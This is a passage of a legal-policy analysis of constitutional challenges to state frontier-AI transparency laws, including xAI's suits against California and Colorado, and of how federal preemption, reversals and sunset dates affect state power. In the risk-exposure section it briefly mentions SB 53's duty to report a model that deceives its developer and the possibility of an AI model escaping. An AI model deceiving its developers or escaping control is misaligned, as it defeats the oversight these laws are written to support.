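The most lenient test comes from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985). Zauderer, an Ohio lawyer, advertised to women injured by the Dalkon Shield contraceptive. He promised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees, but didn't mention that they might still owe court costs. The Supreme Court let Ohio discipline him for the omission. Under the test, a state may require a business to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial information" about its services if the requirement is reasonably related to an interest such as preventing deception, and is not unjustified or unduly burdensome.

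The Court limited that test in *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018). California had required licensed pregnancy clinics, even those opposed to abortion, to post a notice that the state offered free or low-cost services, including abortion. Five justices held that *Zauderer* did not apply because the notice described the state's services rather than the clinics' own, and because abortion is a controversial topic. They also rejected a rule that made unlicensed centers disclose, in as many as 13 languages, that they had no license. That rule failed even the lenient test because California had not shown that the notice would solve a real problem. The majority added that it was not questioning long-accepted safety warnings or factual disclosures about products.

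When *Zauderer* doesn't apply, the state has to prove more:

| Test | Speech it covers | What the state must show |
|---|---|---|
| *Zauderer* | Factual, uncontroversial disclosures about a company's own goods or services | A reasonable link to the state's interest and no undue burden |
| Intermediate scrutiny, from *Central Hudson* (1980) | Other commercial speech | The law directly advances a substantial interest and goes no further than necessary |
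| Strict scrutiny | Speech that isn't commercial | A compelling interest and no less restrictive way to serve it |

States rarely pass strict scrutiny, so whether a disclosure rule is upheld depends largely on whether a court considers the disclosure commercial speech. Courts usually define commercial speech as speech that only proposes a sale. A frontier AI framework doesn't fit that definition, but it does describe a company's product to potential buyers.

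### Two California laws that asked for opinions

California's AB 587, passed in 2022, required social media companies with annual revenues of at least $100 million to post their terms of service and report to the attorney general twice a year. Each report had to say whether the terms defined each of six categories of content, including hate speech, disinformation and foreign political interference, and include any definitions. It also had to give the number of posts the company had flagged and acted on in each category. A material omission could cost a company up to $15,000 per violation per day.

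X Corp., which owns the platform formerly called Twitter, asked a federal court to block the law. The trial judge applied *Zauderer* and refused, reasoning that companies only had to describe their existing policies. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit reversed his decision on the reports about the six categories. The court accepted that a platform's terms of service may be commercial speech. But whether a campus protest slogan counts as hate speech is a political judgment, and writing it into a company policy doesn't make it commercial. California called the law a mere transparency measure, and the court asked, "transparency into what?" It applied strict scrutiny, and the state did not argue that the law could meet that standard.

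X did not challenge the requirement to post terms of service on appeal, so that requirement stayed in force. The judges also did not decide whether California could require companies to report the text of their terms and explain how they enforce them, if the state named no controversial categories.

Less than three weeks earlier, the same judges had considered the California Age-Appropriate Design Code Act. NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Google and Meta, objected to the Act's requirement that companies write a risk report on each online service that children were likely to use. Companies had to assess, among other things, whether the design could expose children to "harmful, or potentially harmful, content", and plan how to reduce any risk before children used the service.

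In *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta* (2024), California pointed out that the reports it required from companies were confidential. The Ninth Circuit answered that the First Amendment can apply even if only the government sees what a company has to write. It also applied strict scrutiny to this requirement. The court reasoned that a company must decide what material is harmful before it can estimate how often children will see it, and that the duty to reduce the risk made companies censors for the state.

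One passage in that opinion helps states that regulate frontier AI. The judges wrote that a duty to measure and report "certain types of risks" from a company's services "might not create a problem". They objected to the Act because the risk it covered was children seeing speech the state disliked. They contrasted the Act with a California privacy rule they described as purely factual, which makes companies count the requests they receive to delete or correct personal data.

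After the trial judge blocked the whole Act, the case returned to the Ninth Circuit, which lifted much of the order in *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta* (2026). NetChoice had brought a facial challenge, which attacks a law in general and not just its application to one company, but it hadn't shown what the Act would require across the full range of businesses it covered. The duty to write risk reports remained blocked. The judges also kept the block on the Act's limits on manipulative design and the use of children's data, because phrases such as "materially detrimental" and "best interests of children" left companies unable to tell what those provisions prohibited.

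### xAI and the training-data law

The pending case with the most bearing on frontier AI laws is xAI's challenge to California's AB 2013. Since January 1, 2026, the law has required developers of generative AI to publish a "high-level summary" of their training data covering 12 topics, including where the data came from, whether any of it is under copyright and whether the developer used synthetic data. *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)* (Sokhansanj, 2026) describes xAI's two main claims, that the law compels speech and that it forces the company to give up trade secrets in violation of the Fifth Amendment. xAI also argues that the law is too vague.

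On March 4, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block California's AI training disclosure law. According to excerpts in The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026), he thought the summaries it requires were probably commercial speech because they help people choose between models. Someone with a medical question, for example, might want to know whether a model had trained on medical data. xAI argued that California was trying to influence its models' political views, but Bernal found nothing in the statute to support that. He was also not persuaded that the meaning of "dataset" was unclear, since xAI had used the word without difficulty throughout its own complaint.

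Bernal was inclined to consider the summaries factual and uncontroversial, but he doubted that *Zauderer* extends far beyond advertisements that might mislead people. He therefore applied intermediate scrutiny and saw "a distinct possibility", but not yet a likelihood, that xAI would win. xAI's evidence was part of the problem, and Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes his complaint about the company's "generalizations and hypotheticals".

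A different panel of Ninth Circuit judges heard xAI's appeal on November 18. They had not ruled by November 28, and developers still had to publish summaries of their training data, according to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026). xAI wants the court to apply strict scrutiny and says that rivals could learn what data to collect from even a partial account of its sources. California replies that the company hasn't identified any secret it would have to reveal. At the hearing, Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end.

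The summaries that companies have published so far are vague, which weakens both sides' arguments. OpenAI's summary lists broad sources such as public material, partnerships, users and synthetic data, and Popular AI describes xAI's as similarly general. It is hard to find a trade secret in a list like that, or to see how it would help anyone choose a model. Under intermediate scrutiny, California has to show that the law directly advances its purpose, so the list's limited usefulness seems to me a better argument for xAI than the one about secrets.

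Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that legal experts fear a ruling for xAI could undo other transparency laws, including future ones. Lawfare is less alarmed, arguing that such laws remain viable but that courts have become less predictable and drafting matters more than many policymakers assume. Which test the courts apply will probably matter more than who wins at this stage. If the Ninth Circuit applies *Zauderer*, most of SB 53 should be safe. If it applies intermediate scrutiny, California will need evidence that people use the disclosures. Strict scrutiny would put SB 53's public reports at serious risk. New York and Illinois are in other circuits, whose judges don't have to follow the Ninth.

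### Suits against other state AI laws

Nobody appears to have sued over SB 53, the RAISE Act or Illinois's SB 315 by early December 2026. That is only weak evidence that the laws are constitutional, because the largest developers were publishing safety frameworks before California required them and so had little to gain from suing.

xAI did sue over Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination, on April 9, 2026. It argued that the law would make developers rework their models' answers to fit the state's views, and Squire Patton Boggs' *The Colorado AI Act Hits a Wall* (2026) lists claims under the First Amendment, the Commerce Clause, due process and equal protection. When the Justice Department joined the case, it objected separately to an exemption for AI systems used to increase diversity or redress past discrimination, as Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s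 Algorithmic Discrimination Law* explains.

Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026) reports that a magistrate judge suspended enforcement of Colorado's AI law on April 27, after xAI, the Justice Department and the state's attorney general jointly asked to pause the case. Colorado replaced the law while the case was still paused. Proskauer's *Major Developments Put Colorado’s AI Law on Ice Ahead of Implementation* (2026) calls the replacement a narrower framework for automated decisions. According to HR Dive (2026), the judge's order gave xAI 28 days after any new law to seek an injunction or amend its complaint, so the company could have challenged the replacement too.

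xAI challenged Minnesota's ban on tools that make fake nude images as a restriction on speech, suing five days before the law took effect on August 1. On September 4, a judge refused to block the ban, mainly because xAI had waited almost three months after the governor signed it. The judge did not discuss whether the First Amendment claim was sound. xAI appealed the same day, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*. In October, gen-ai.news' *Elon Musk’s xAI Blocks Minnesota’s Landmark Ban on AI Nudification Apps* (2026) reported that xAI had blocked the law. But it cites no ruling and places the block before the law took effect, which can't be right, so the outcome is uncertain. The case has little bearing on disclosure rules.

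### Whether one state can regulate for the whole country

The Constitution gives Congress power over commerce among the states. Courts have long inferred that this also limits the states, even when Congress has not acted, a limit lawyers call the dormant Commerce Clause. It mainly bars protectionism, which means a state may not favor its own businesses over those from elsewhere. The three frontier laws don't favor in-state businesses, and California's falls hardest on companies based there.

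Opponents of state AI laws also make a more ambitious argument about interstate commerce. A developer usually trains one model for the whole country and cannot cheaply train another for a single state. They argue that if California's rules shape that model, Californians are in effect making rules for Texans, who have no vote in California. The Justice Department listed interstate commerce first among the grounds on which its AI task force would sue.

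The Supreme Court rejected a very similar argument in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). Californians had voted to ban the sale of pork from the offspring of sows kept in cramped pens, wherever the farm was. The state imports nearly all its pork, so farmers elsewhere would pay most of the cost of complying. All nine justices refused to adopt a general rule against state laws that in practice control business in other states. Many ordinary state laws do that to some extent, and a company that wants to sell to customers in a state has to follow that state's rules on what it sells them.

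The pork producers also relied on an older balancing test from *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), under which a state law fails if its burden on interstate commerce is "clearly excessive" compared with its local benefits. They lost that argument too, but only by five votes to four, and the majority disagreed on the reason. Some thought judges had no way to weigh farmers' costs against voters' moral objections. Others thought the producers had not described a substantial burden. Six justices would keep the balancing test in some form, so an AI developer can still try using it to challenge a state disclosure rule.

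A dormant Commerce Clause claim would be hard to win against a disclosure law. Writing a framework costs far less than rebuilding barns, and a company can send much the same document to all three states. Litigants don't seem to have much faith in the claim. X Corp. included it in its complaint against AB 587 but didn't rely on it when asking for an injunction, and the Justice Department based its Colorado case on equal protection instead.

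The claim would be stronger against a state that banned the release of a model, as New York's legislature tried to do in 2025 for models that posed an unreasonable risk. A company that runs its model on its own servers could refuse customers in New York, but one that publishes the weights for anyone to download cannot keep them out of a single state, so New York's ban would come close to a national ban for open models. The burden would also be heavier if two states made demands that no single model could satisfy, though the current frontier laws do not conflict in this way.

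### Which frontier duties are most exposed

The First Amendment is therefore the larger threat to a state transparency law, but it doesn't threaten every duty equally. Judging from the California cases, the order is roughly this:

| Duty | Exposure | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Report incidents to the state in confidence | Low | Mostly facts about events |
| Undergo an independent audit | Low, but higher for the published summary | Opening records to an auditor is mostly conduct |
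| Publish a frontier AI framework | Moderate | Describes the company's own procedures, but some topics call for judgment |
| Publish opinions on catastrophic risk | Highest | Closest to the reports in *NetChoice* |

The First Amendment applies to incident reports even when they are confidential, as *NetChoice* makes clear, and in 2021 the Supreme Court struck down California's requirement that charities privately disclose their major donors. Requirements to file incident reports are defensible because they cover matters of fact, such as whether model weights were stolen. The hardest to defend is SB 53's requirement to report a model that deceives its developer, because the developer must judge whether the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

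An audit requires a company to hire an auditor and hand over documents. The Illinois auditor reports on whether the developer has followed its framework, which is closer to checking accounts than to taking a side in a political debate. The public summary is speech, but it concerns the company's own compliance.

An SB 53 framework resembles the terms of service in *X Corp.*, where the judges left open whether a state could require companies to explain how they enforce their rules. Developers choose their own commitments under SB 53, but a developer could compare the statute's list of required topics to AB 587's six categories. California lost in *X Corp.* despite arguing that companies were free to have no policy on hate speech at all.

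Summaries of catastrophic risk are the most exposed to challenge because they require a prediction on a disputed subject. Some people in the industry regard the escape of an AI model as science fiction, and a company that agrees could object to describing it as a serious possibility. The state's best answer relies on *NetChoice* itself, since deaths from a weapon or a cyberattack are not disfavored speech and a developer is free to report that it found no significant risk. For decades, securities law has also required listed companies to describe the risks to their business. A developer might reply that a model helps with a weapon by producing text, so the state is still asking about speech. A court could accept that, but intermediate scrutiny seems more likely than strict scrutiny, and a state has a good chance of passing it when the harm is so severe.

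Most of the duties on which New York and Illinois go further than California are less vulnerable to First Amendment challenges. A shorter reporting deadline requires the same speech sooner, and an audit compels little speech. If a federal ceiling removed those duties, it would eliminate rules that courts would probably have upheld.

### What a federal law would inherit

The First Amendment would also apply if Congress passed the same disclosure duties. The amendment's text names Congress, and courts applied it to the states only later. In 2015 a federal appeals court struck down the part of a federal rule that made companies say publicly when they had not found their products free of minerals that finance war in central Africa. A federal copy of SB 53 would raise the same questions about risk summaries as SB 53, and xAI or another developer could bring the same suit.

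The Commerce Clause works differently because it gives Congress power to regulate interstate commerce while limiting the states' power to do so. A federal transparency law could therefore apply nationwide without the objection that it reached too far. Congress can also let states burden interstate commerce in ways they otherwise could not, if it says so clearly enough. A federal floor that expressly allowed states to require more would thus protect a stricter state law from preemption and give the state an answer to a Commerce Clause claim like the one in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross*.

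Because federal and state disclosure rules share a First Amendment weakness, a federal ceiling on state rules is riskier for the public than it looks. Suppose Congress requires frameworks and risk summaries and bars states from adding anything, and a court then strikes down the risk summary requirement. The preemption clause might well survive, because judges usually try to save the rest of a statute. States could not then try a more careful version, such as a confidential report limited to test results, even if it would have survived a First Amendment challenge. States are already in much the same position with cigarette warnings. For AI, Congress could avoid this by providing that the bar on state rules lapses wherever a court blocks the matching federal duty.

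## Asking how long the preemption will last: reversals and sunset dates

A state that loses a rule to a federal ceiling can get its power back if Congress changes the law, or if the preemption has a sunset date and Congress lets it expire. The length of the wait can matter more than the size of the first loss. In the earlier example of a state that would have tightened its rule every year, the state lost 3 point-years of strictness under a three-year ceiling and 45 under a ten-year one.

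### How often Congress reverses preemption

In *Garcia v. San Antonio Metropolitan Transit Authority* (1985), Justice Harry Blackmun wrote that states' main protection against federal overreach is their influence in national politics. Zimmerman's *Congressional Preemption* discusses the resulting "Blackmun Thesis", under which states should seek relief from preemption in Congress rather than in court. Critics of preemption reply that Congress rarely gives power back.

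The usual tallies show how often Congress takes power from the states. Zimmerman's *Innovative Congressional Minimum Standards Preemption Statutes* counts more than seven hundred preemption statutes, after rapid growth since the 1960s. Center for Effective Government's *States Losing Ability to Protect Public Due to Federal Preemptions* reports that Representative Henry Waxman, a Democrat criticizing a Republican Congress, counted 27 laws with 39 preemption provisions in the five years to June 2006. Neither total shows how long the preemption lasted, and both count a law on one product the same as a law on a whole industry.

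The best evidence on reversals comes from *Congressional Overrides of Supreme Court Statutory Interpretation Decisions, 1967–2011* (Christiansen and Eskridge, 2014). Christiansen and Eskridge searched committee reports and the later history of Supreme Court decisions for statutes that changed the Court's reading of a federal law. They found 286 such overrides, affecting 275 decisions on every kind of subject. Half came within 4.64 years of the decision. That figure covers only decisions Congress did override, so it doesn't mean a state can expect relief in five years.

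Few of these overrides concern preemption. Four on the list for 1992 to 2011 clearly do, and two of those took power from the states. One gave the FCC a role in local telephone service that the Court had denied it in *Louisiana Public Service Commission*. The other expanded federal control over railroads after the Court had upheld a Minnesota law on abandoned lines.

The list also misses some reversals. It includes the 2009 tobacco law and the 2010 Dodd-Frank Act, but only for their effects on other decisions. The tobacco law also reopened part of what *Lorillard* had closed to the states, and Dodd-Frank reversed *Watters*, the case about Wachovia's mortgage subsidiary. With those two added, and an earlier one from Hawaii, the reversals in the states' favor look like this:

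| Supreme Court ruling | Reversed | What states got back | Kind of bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawaii's health insurance law (1981) | 1983 | That one law, mostly frozen as it stood in 1974 | Tax |
| *Adams Fruit v. Barrett* (1990) | 1995 | Limits on injured farmworkers' lawsuits | Single issue |
| *Barnett Bank v. Nelson* (1996) | 1999 | 13 kinds of rule on banks' insurance sales | Banking reform |
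| *Lorillard v. Reilly* (2001) | 2009 | Limits on the time, place and manner of cigarette advertising | Tobacco regulation |
| *Watters v. Wachovia* (2007) | 2010 | Power over national banks' subsidiaries | Financial reform |

Most of these reversals gave back only part of what the states had lost. Hawaii could keep requiring employers to provide health insurance, but it could not substantially improve the requirement. Returning power to states also does not always strengthen protection. In *Adams Fruit*, the Court let migrant farmworkers sue under federal law even though Florida limited them to workers' compensation, but Congress later sided with Florida's limit.

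According to a 2007 study in the Harvard Law Review, *New Evidence on the Presumption Against Preemption*, the Supreme Court decided an average of more than six preemption cases a term from 1983 to 2003. The Court found preemption in about half of them, or roughly 65. The table shows that Congress reversed three decisions from that period, or about one in twenty. The true share is probably somewhat higher, because the table is incomplete and leaves out reversals before 1992 or after 2011. Even if the share were twice as high, a state that lost in the Supreme Court would have had little reason to expect Congress to reverse the decision.

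Congress's silence could mean that it agreed with the other decisions, or that nobody cared much about them. But agreement can't fully explain the silence. Christiansen and Eskridge counted 104 overrides in the 1990s and only 28 in the 2000s, and it is hard to believe that Congress had come to agree with the Court that much more often. They attribute the drop to party divisions and to an agenda that had moved toward terrorism, taxes and spending.

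They also found that Congress has overridden almost none of the Court's many decisions on ERISA, the 1974 employee benefits law, which has one of the broadest preemption clauses in federal law. They consider those decisions confused and impractical. They think Congress has mostly left them in place because banks and unions are evenly matched and no member has wanted to take on such a dull subject.

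### Why device makers kept their protection and banks lost some of theirs

A few months after *Riegel*, House Democrats introduced the Medical Device Safety Act. It would have added a sentence to the device clause saying that the clause did not affect lawsuits for damages under state law. They introduced it again in March 2009, when conditions seemed ideal because Democrats held both chambers and the presidency, and Waxman, a sponsor, chaired the House committee responsible for it. Committees held hearings, but neither chamber voted on the bill. The health care legislation of March 2010 put a tax on medical devices but did not change the preemption clause.

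The bill's supporters had no recent scandal as large as the Dalkon Shield, and the manufacturers warned that lawsuits would slow innovation. The government had also supported Medtronic in *Riegel*, and Christiansen and Eskridge found that Congress is much less likely to override a decision that a federal agency defended. By 2009, however, a new administration was in office.

Attempts to let patients sue generic drug manufacturers over inadequate warnings also failed. After *PLIVA*, members of Congress proposed a bill to let these manufacturers strengthen their own warnings, which would have removed the reason for preemption, but it did not pass. FDA proposed a rule in 2013 that would have done the same, then withdrew it in 2018.

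National banks lost some of their protection after the financial crisis. In 2004 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) had exempted them from much of the states' legislation against abusive mortgages, so when the mortgage market collapsed, the states could point to what they had tried to do. Dodd-Frank, signed in July 2010, made these changes:

- State consumer laws apply to a national bank's subsidiaries.
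- A state consumer finance law that treats national and state banks alike generally gives way only if it prevents or significantly interferes with a national bank's powers, or if another federal law displaces it.
- OCC must decide case by case, with substantial evidence, and review each decision to preempt at least every five years.

The correction came six and a half years after the OCC's rules, too late to help people who had already taken out the loans. It was also incomplete, because national banks are still exempt from state laws that significantly interfere with their powers. The Supreme Court was still explaining that test in 2024, in *Cantero*.

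Congress also narrowed the reach of federal law on arbitration, in which a private decision-maker replaces a court. The Supreme Court has read the Federal Arbitration Act of 1925 to displace state laws that single out arbitration agreements for special limits. In 2018, New York barred employers from requiring arbitration of sexual harassment claims, but a federal judge held the next year that the 1925 Act preempted the ban. In March 2022, Congress let people with sexual harassment or sexual assault claims refuse arbitration even if they had agreed to it in advance. The House passed the bill 335 to 97.

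That law followed more than four years of public anger over harassment, including cases that arbitration had kept private. It passed as a single-subject bill, which shows that a reversal doesn't have to be part of a larger one. A much broader bill, covering most consumer and employment disputes, passed the House later that month but not the Senate, so states still can't ban forced arbitration in those disputes.

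A scandal or crisis helped bring about the reversals in both banking and arbitration. Organized supporters also matter, though the device bill failed even with injured patients and trial lawyers behind it. A divided industry may help more. Philip Morris, the largest American cigarette company, supported the 2009 tobacco law while several rivals opposed it. Reversals pass more easily as part of a large bill, because opponents who block the bill also lose other provisions they want.

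Relying on a crisis to make Congress restore state power is a poor approach for frontier AI, because the correction would come after the harm that the state laws were meant to make less likely. A state could learn from a smaller incident, but only if someone reported it, and a weak federal reporting rule might keep it from the public.

### Two sunsets that Congress removed

A sunset is supposed to spare states the wait for a reversal. In 1998 Congress barred states and cities from imposing new taxes on internet access, and from taxing online commerce more heavily than other sales, for three years. Congressional Research Service's *The Internet Tax Freedom Act* reports that Congress extended this moratorium eight times before making it permanent:

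| Date of renewal | New end date | How Congress did it |
|---|---|---|
| November 28, 2001 | November 1, 2003 | Separate law, after the first term had run out |
| December 3, 2004 | November 1, 2007 | Separate law, after a lapse of 13 months |
| October 31, 2007 | November 1, 2014 | Separate law, one day before the deadline |
| Five times in 2014 and 2015 | Finally October 1, 2016 | Spending laws |
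| February 24, 2016 | None | Trade law |

*Internet Tax Freedom Act* (Multistate Tax Commission, 2023) lists the dates of the early renewals. The long lapse began on November 1, 2003 (Maguire and Noto, *Internet Taxation*, 2005). The House had voted that September to make the moratorium permanent (Mark, *Think Tank*, 2003), but the Senate had not acted. Some senators, including former governors, worried about the states' lost revenue, and states and the industry disagreed over whether the moratorium covered fast connections over telephone lines.

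States gained little from the lapse because the renewal applied retroactively from the day the lapse began. Taxgirl's *Congress Makes Internet Access Tax Ban Permanent* (2016) quotes the amended statute, whose period started on November 1, 2003. The renewal gave certain existing taxes two more years, but only if a state had been collecting them before that date, so a new tax introduced during the lapse would not have lasted.

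The permanent ban also had to be attached to a larger bill to pass. Taxgirl notes that a separate bill to make the ban permanent had stalled in the Senate. Congress then added a few lines making it permanent to a trade act, which the Senate passed by 75 to 20, according to Journal of Accountancy's *Congress enacts permanent ban on state and local internet taxes* (2016).

The part of the law that protected states did end on schedule. Thirteen states had taxed internet access before October 1998, and a savings clause let them continue. By 2016 only seven still did, collecting a combined total of about $563 million a year. The trade act made the ban on state taxes permanent but kept this exception only until June 30, 2020, and Congress did not extend it. It is therefore worth checking which provision a bill's sunset date ends.

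In 1996 Congress amended the Fair Credit Reporting Act to bar states from regulating several parts of the credit reporting business, such as how quickly a credit bureau must investigate a disputed entry. From January 1, 2004, an exception would have let states pass new laws on those subjects if the laws gave consumers greater protection and said they were meant to supplement the federal act. On December 4, 2003, four weeks before the exception would have taken effect, President George W. Bush signed a law removing it.

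In return for continued preemption, the 2003 law gave everyone a free credit report each year and let victims of identity theft place fraud alerts on their files. Several states already required free reports, but most did not. The approaching deadline had given consumer advocates leverage, because lenders and credit bureaus badly wanted to keep a single national rule. The new preemption had no expiry date, so advocates lost that leverage. A few months before the 2003 law, California had passed a financial privacy law. In 2005, a federal appeals court held that the federal credit reporting law preempted part of it.

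### Temporary bars that did end

Some temporary bars on state rules do expire. By 1980, inflation had pushed interest rates above the maximum that many states allowed lenders to charge. Congress suspended those limits for many business and farm loans for three years and let the suspension end on April 1, 1983. Rates had fallen by then, so lenders needed the suspension less.

The Y2K Act of 1999 overrode some state law on lawsuits over computers that could not handle the change to the year 2000. It covered only failures that happened before January 1, 2003. The widespread failures people feared did not happen, so no one had much reason to ask for an extension.

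The first federal cigarette law barred state rules about health statements in advertising, but that bar lapsed in July 1969. The following April, Congress replaced it with a much broader clause that had no end date.

These five examples are too few to give a reliable rate, but they suggest asking whether the protected industry will still want preemption when it expires. The bars on business-loan limits and Y2K lawsuits ended after the problems behind them had faded. Internet companies, credit bureaus and cigarette makers still wanted their protection when the deadline came, and all eventually got it without a time limit. A draft federal AI bill from June 2026, which limits its preemption to three years, looks more like these last three cases, because AI developers will probably still want a national ceiling three years after getting one.

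### Why the default matters

A bill can fail because a committee chair never schedules it, the House rejects it, the Senate lacks the 60 votes usually needed to end debate, or the president vetoes it. Supporters of an existing law can keep it by winning at any one of these points, because a bill to change it has to get past all of them in the same two-year Congress. This favors whatever law is already in force, including a ceiling on state rules that most members would not vote for today.

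A sunset shifts the burden of passing a law from the states to the industry. Under permanent preemption, states have to get a repeal through every stage of Congress, while the industry only has to block it. When temporary preemption is about to end, the industry needs a new law, which the states' allies can stop at any stage. *Against Preemption* (Hills, 2007) argues that federalism can improve how Congress makes laws, and sunsets are one way it could. Companies that want a national rule usually have the money and the motive to put the subject on Congress's agenda. If they also need votes for renewal, they may have to accept a better federal standard, as lenders did in 2003.

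A sunset date helps more when renewal is harder. When Congress renewed the internet tax moratorium through separate laws, it missed the deadline twice and met it once with a day to spare. After it began renewing the moratorium through spending laws in 2014, no gap lasted more than a few days. A senator who wanted to end the moratorium would then have had to oppose a bill that kept the government open, which is a large political risk to take over a state tax power.

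The effect is easy to estimate with invented numbers. Suppose Congress has a 3% chance each year of repealing a permanent bar. Alternatively, the bar lasts three years at a time, Congress never repeals it early, and each renewal is for another three years:

| Design | Assumption | Chance the bar is in force in year ten |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent | 3% chance of repeal each year | 76% |
| Three-year sunset | 90% chance of renewal each time | 73% |
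| Three-year sunset | 50% chance of renewal each time | 13% |

A sunset differs enormously from permanent preemption if its renewal is uncertain, but barely if Congress almost always renews it. The second row makes the states' position look better than it is, because it leaves out the possibility that Congress makes the preemption permanent along the way.

Even if preemption does lapse, states might lack working rules for some time. Preemption normally makes a state law unenforceable without repealing it, so California could start enforcing SB 53 again if the federal bar ended and the legislature had left the statute on the books. Illinois's audits would be harder to restart if auditors had never built a business in the state. And where a sunset lifts the bar only for laws passed after a certain date, as the credit reporting sunset would have, a legislature has to pass its rule again, which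 it may hesitate to do if Congress habitually renews the bar retroactively.

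## Weighing what a uniform ceiling gains and costs

A long-lasting federal ceiling does harm only if the state rules it blocks would have been worth having, and it also brings some benefits. Lawyers have argued about this tradeoff for decades. Economists have measured parts of it in mortgage lending and medical devices, where a change in the law freed some companies from state rules or lawsuits while others remained subject to them.

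### The case for a ceiling

A company that sells one product nationwide can lose a lot of money when states set different rules for making it. The Center for Progressive Reform, discussing two books that argue for keeping state law alongside federal law, accepts that preemption is sometimes justified when physical requirements conflict or when different rules destroy economies of scale, but it considers such cases rare. The size of the loss depends on what the rules govern. If adapting a report costs a company $100,000 per state, satisfying all 50 costs $5 million. A single state's rule that forces the company to build a second version of its product might cost ten times as much.

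A ceiling also lets companies plan. Under a floor, a manufacturer that redesigns its product for one state can face a stricter rule from another the next year.

Another argument for a uniform ceiling is that one state shouldn't govern the rest. People usually defend state power by saying that states can try out policies and that their governments answer more directly to voters. In *Backdoor Federalization*, Issacharoff and Sharkey (2006) examine when these defenses fail, particularly when a state's laws push costs onto outsiders. Suppose a state has 10% of a product's buyers. Its juries award residents $100 million, and the manufacturer recovers the money by raising its price everywhere. The state's residents collect the full $100 million but pay only $10 million of it, and buyers in other states, who can't vote there, pay the other $90 million.

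But a state's rules can also benefit outsiders. If a manufacturer responds to one state's safety rule by improving the product everywhere, that state may have paid to write and enforce a rule that mostly helps people elsewhere. Such states will tend to require too little. A federal floor would correct this, while a ceiling could make it worse.

Federal agencies can also hire specialists whom most states couldn't afford, and they can weigh a product's benefits and dangers for the whole country, as the FDA did with the catheter in *Riegel*. These advantages support a ceiling only on questions the agency has examined.

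The most persuasive argument for a ceiling may be political. In *Timing and Form of Federal Regulation*, DeShazo and Freeman (2007) use climate change to show how state action can lead both sides to ask for a federal law at the same time. Environmental groups and the active states want national standards that spread the cost. Industry wants protection from the states, a motive DeShazo and Freeman call defensive preemption. A national rule may therefore be possible only if it includes a ceiling, and that rule would also cover people whose own states would never have passed one.

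The three imaginary states from the beginning give a rough idea of when a ceiling is worth accepting. Their average strictness was 3.3 with no federal law, 4 with a ceiling and 5 with a floor. The floor adds two and a half times as much as the ceiling, so on that measure a ceiling bill is the better choice only if it is more than two and a half times as likely to pass. That could well be true if industry can block the floor. But if the strictest state would have raised its standard from 7 to 9 without a federal law, the average would have reached 4 anyway, and the ceiling would add nothing.

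Industry also has less reason to bargain again once a ceiling has removed the threat of new state rules.

### The case for leaving states room

Buzbee (2007), in *Asymmetrical Regulation*, argues that federal floors and ceilings are fundamentally different, because only a floor leaves other institutions able to act. He prefers to call a ceiling a "unitary federal choice". A ceiling shuts out state regulators, and it can also shut out courts, where injured people have their own reasons to look for evidence and their own ways of getting it.

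Regulators make mistakes because they lack information that companies have, they put off revisions, and the industry they supervise may gain too much influence over them. Buzbee objects to a ceiling because it gives one institution the final decision despite these weaknesses. In an extreme example of what can result, cigarette warnings still date from 1984.

A second regulator catches more dangerous products but also restricts more safe ones. Suppose a federal agency misses 30% of dangerous products and a state agency, working independently, misses 50%. Together they miss only 15%. But if each also wrongly restricts 10% of safe products, together they restrict 19%. The real gain in safety would probably be smaller, because two agencies that rely on the same company documents tend to overlook the same dangers. Whether the second agency is worth having depends on how much worse it is to miss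 a danger than to hold back a useful product.

Lawsuits can also produce information that no regulator has asked for. Horvath argues in *Medical Device Dangers* that testing for risks is expensive and that the threat of lawsuits gives manufacturers a reason to pay for it. Horvath puts the toll from devices over ten recent years at up to 1.7 million people injured and 83,000 killed. Those totals don't measure how many of the injuries more lawsuits would have prevented.

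Buzbee's argument is weaker where state rules also become outdated. A floor lets 50 legislatures add requirements, and nothing makes them remove the ones that no longer help. His argument is stronger for dangers that nobody foresaw when Congress acted, since under a ceiling the states have to wait for the federal government to notice the problem.

### National banks and risky mortgages

The best evidence on what happens when a federal ceiling displaces stronger state rules comes from 2004, when the federal bank regulator freed national banks from many state laws against abusive mortgages. The regulator's own standard barred loans based mainly on what a home would fetch in foreclosure, without regard to the borrower's ability to repay. This thinner rule replaced the detailed state laws for national banks, while independent mortgage companies in the same states still had to obey them.

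This let researchers compare national banks with independent lenders in the same state, and states that had strong lending laws with states that didn't. An invented example shows why both comparisons are useful. Suppose that after 2004 the default rate in states with strong laws rises by 4 percentage points on national banks' loans and by 2 on independent lenders' loans. The extra 2 points might be due to preemption, or national banks might have become more reckless everywhere. If the default rate on national banks' loans also rose by 1 point more than the rate on independent lenders' loans in states without such laws, only the remaining point looks like an effect of preemption.

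*The Impact of Federal Preemption of State Antipredatory Lending Laws* (Ding, Quercia and colleagues, 2012), first released in 2010 as *The Preemption Effect*, used both kinds of variation. It found that in states with strong laws, national banks' loans became more likely to default after preemption, relative to loans from independent mortgage companies.

Di Maggio, Kermani and Korgaonkar found in *Partial deregulation and competition* (2019) that national banks freed from state laws made significantly more loans with prepayment penalties than national banks in states that had no such laws. These penalties charge borrowers for paying off a loan early, which makes it expensive to refinance a bad one. Their 2015 draft, *Deregulation, Competition and the Race to the Bottom*, also reported an increase in loans with negative amortization, where the monthly payments don't cover the interest and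 the debt grows.

The result on prepayment penalties is the more convincing of the two because lenders choose a loan's terms directly, whereas defaults also depend on house prices and whether borrowers keep their jobs. The main threat to both studies is that something other than preemption might have changed national banks' lending specifically in the states with strong laws. For example, a lender that planned to make risky loans there could switch to a national charter. National banks' loans would then look worse even if the state's borrowers were getting much the same loans as before.

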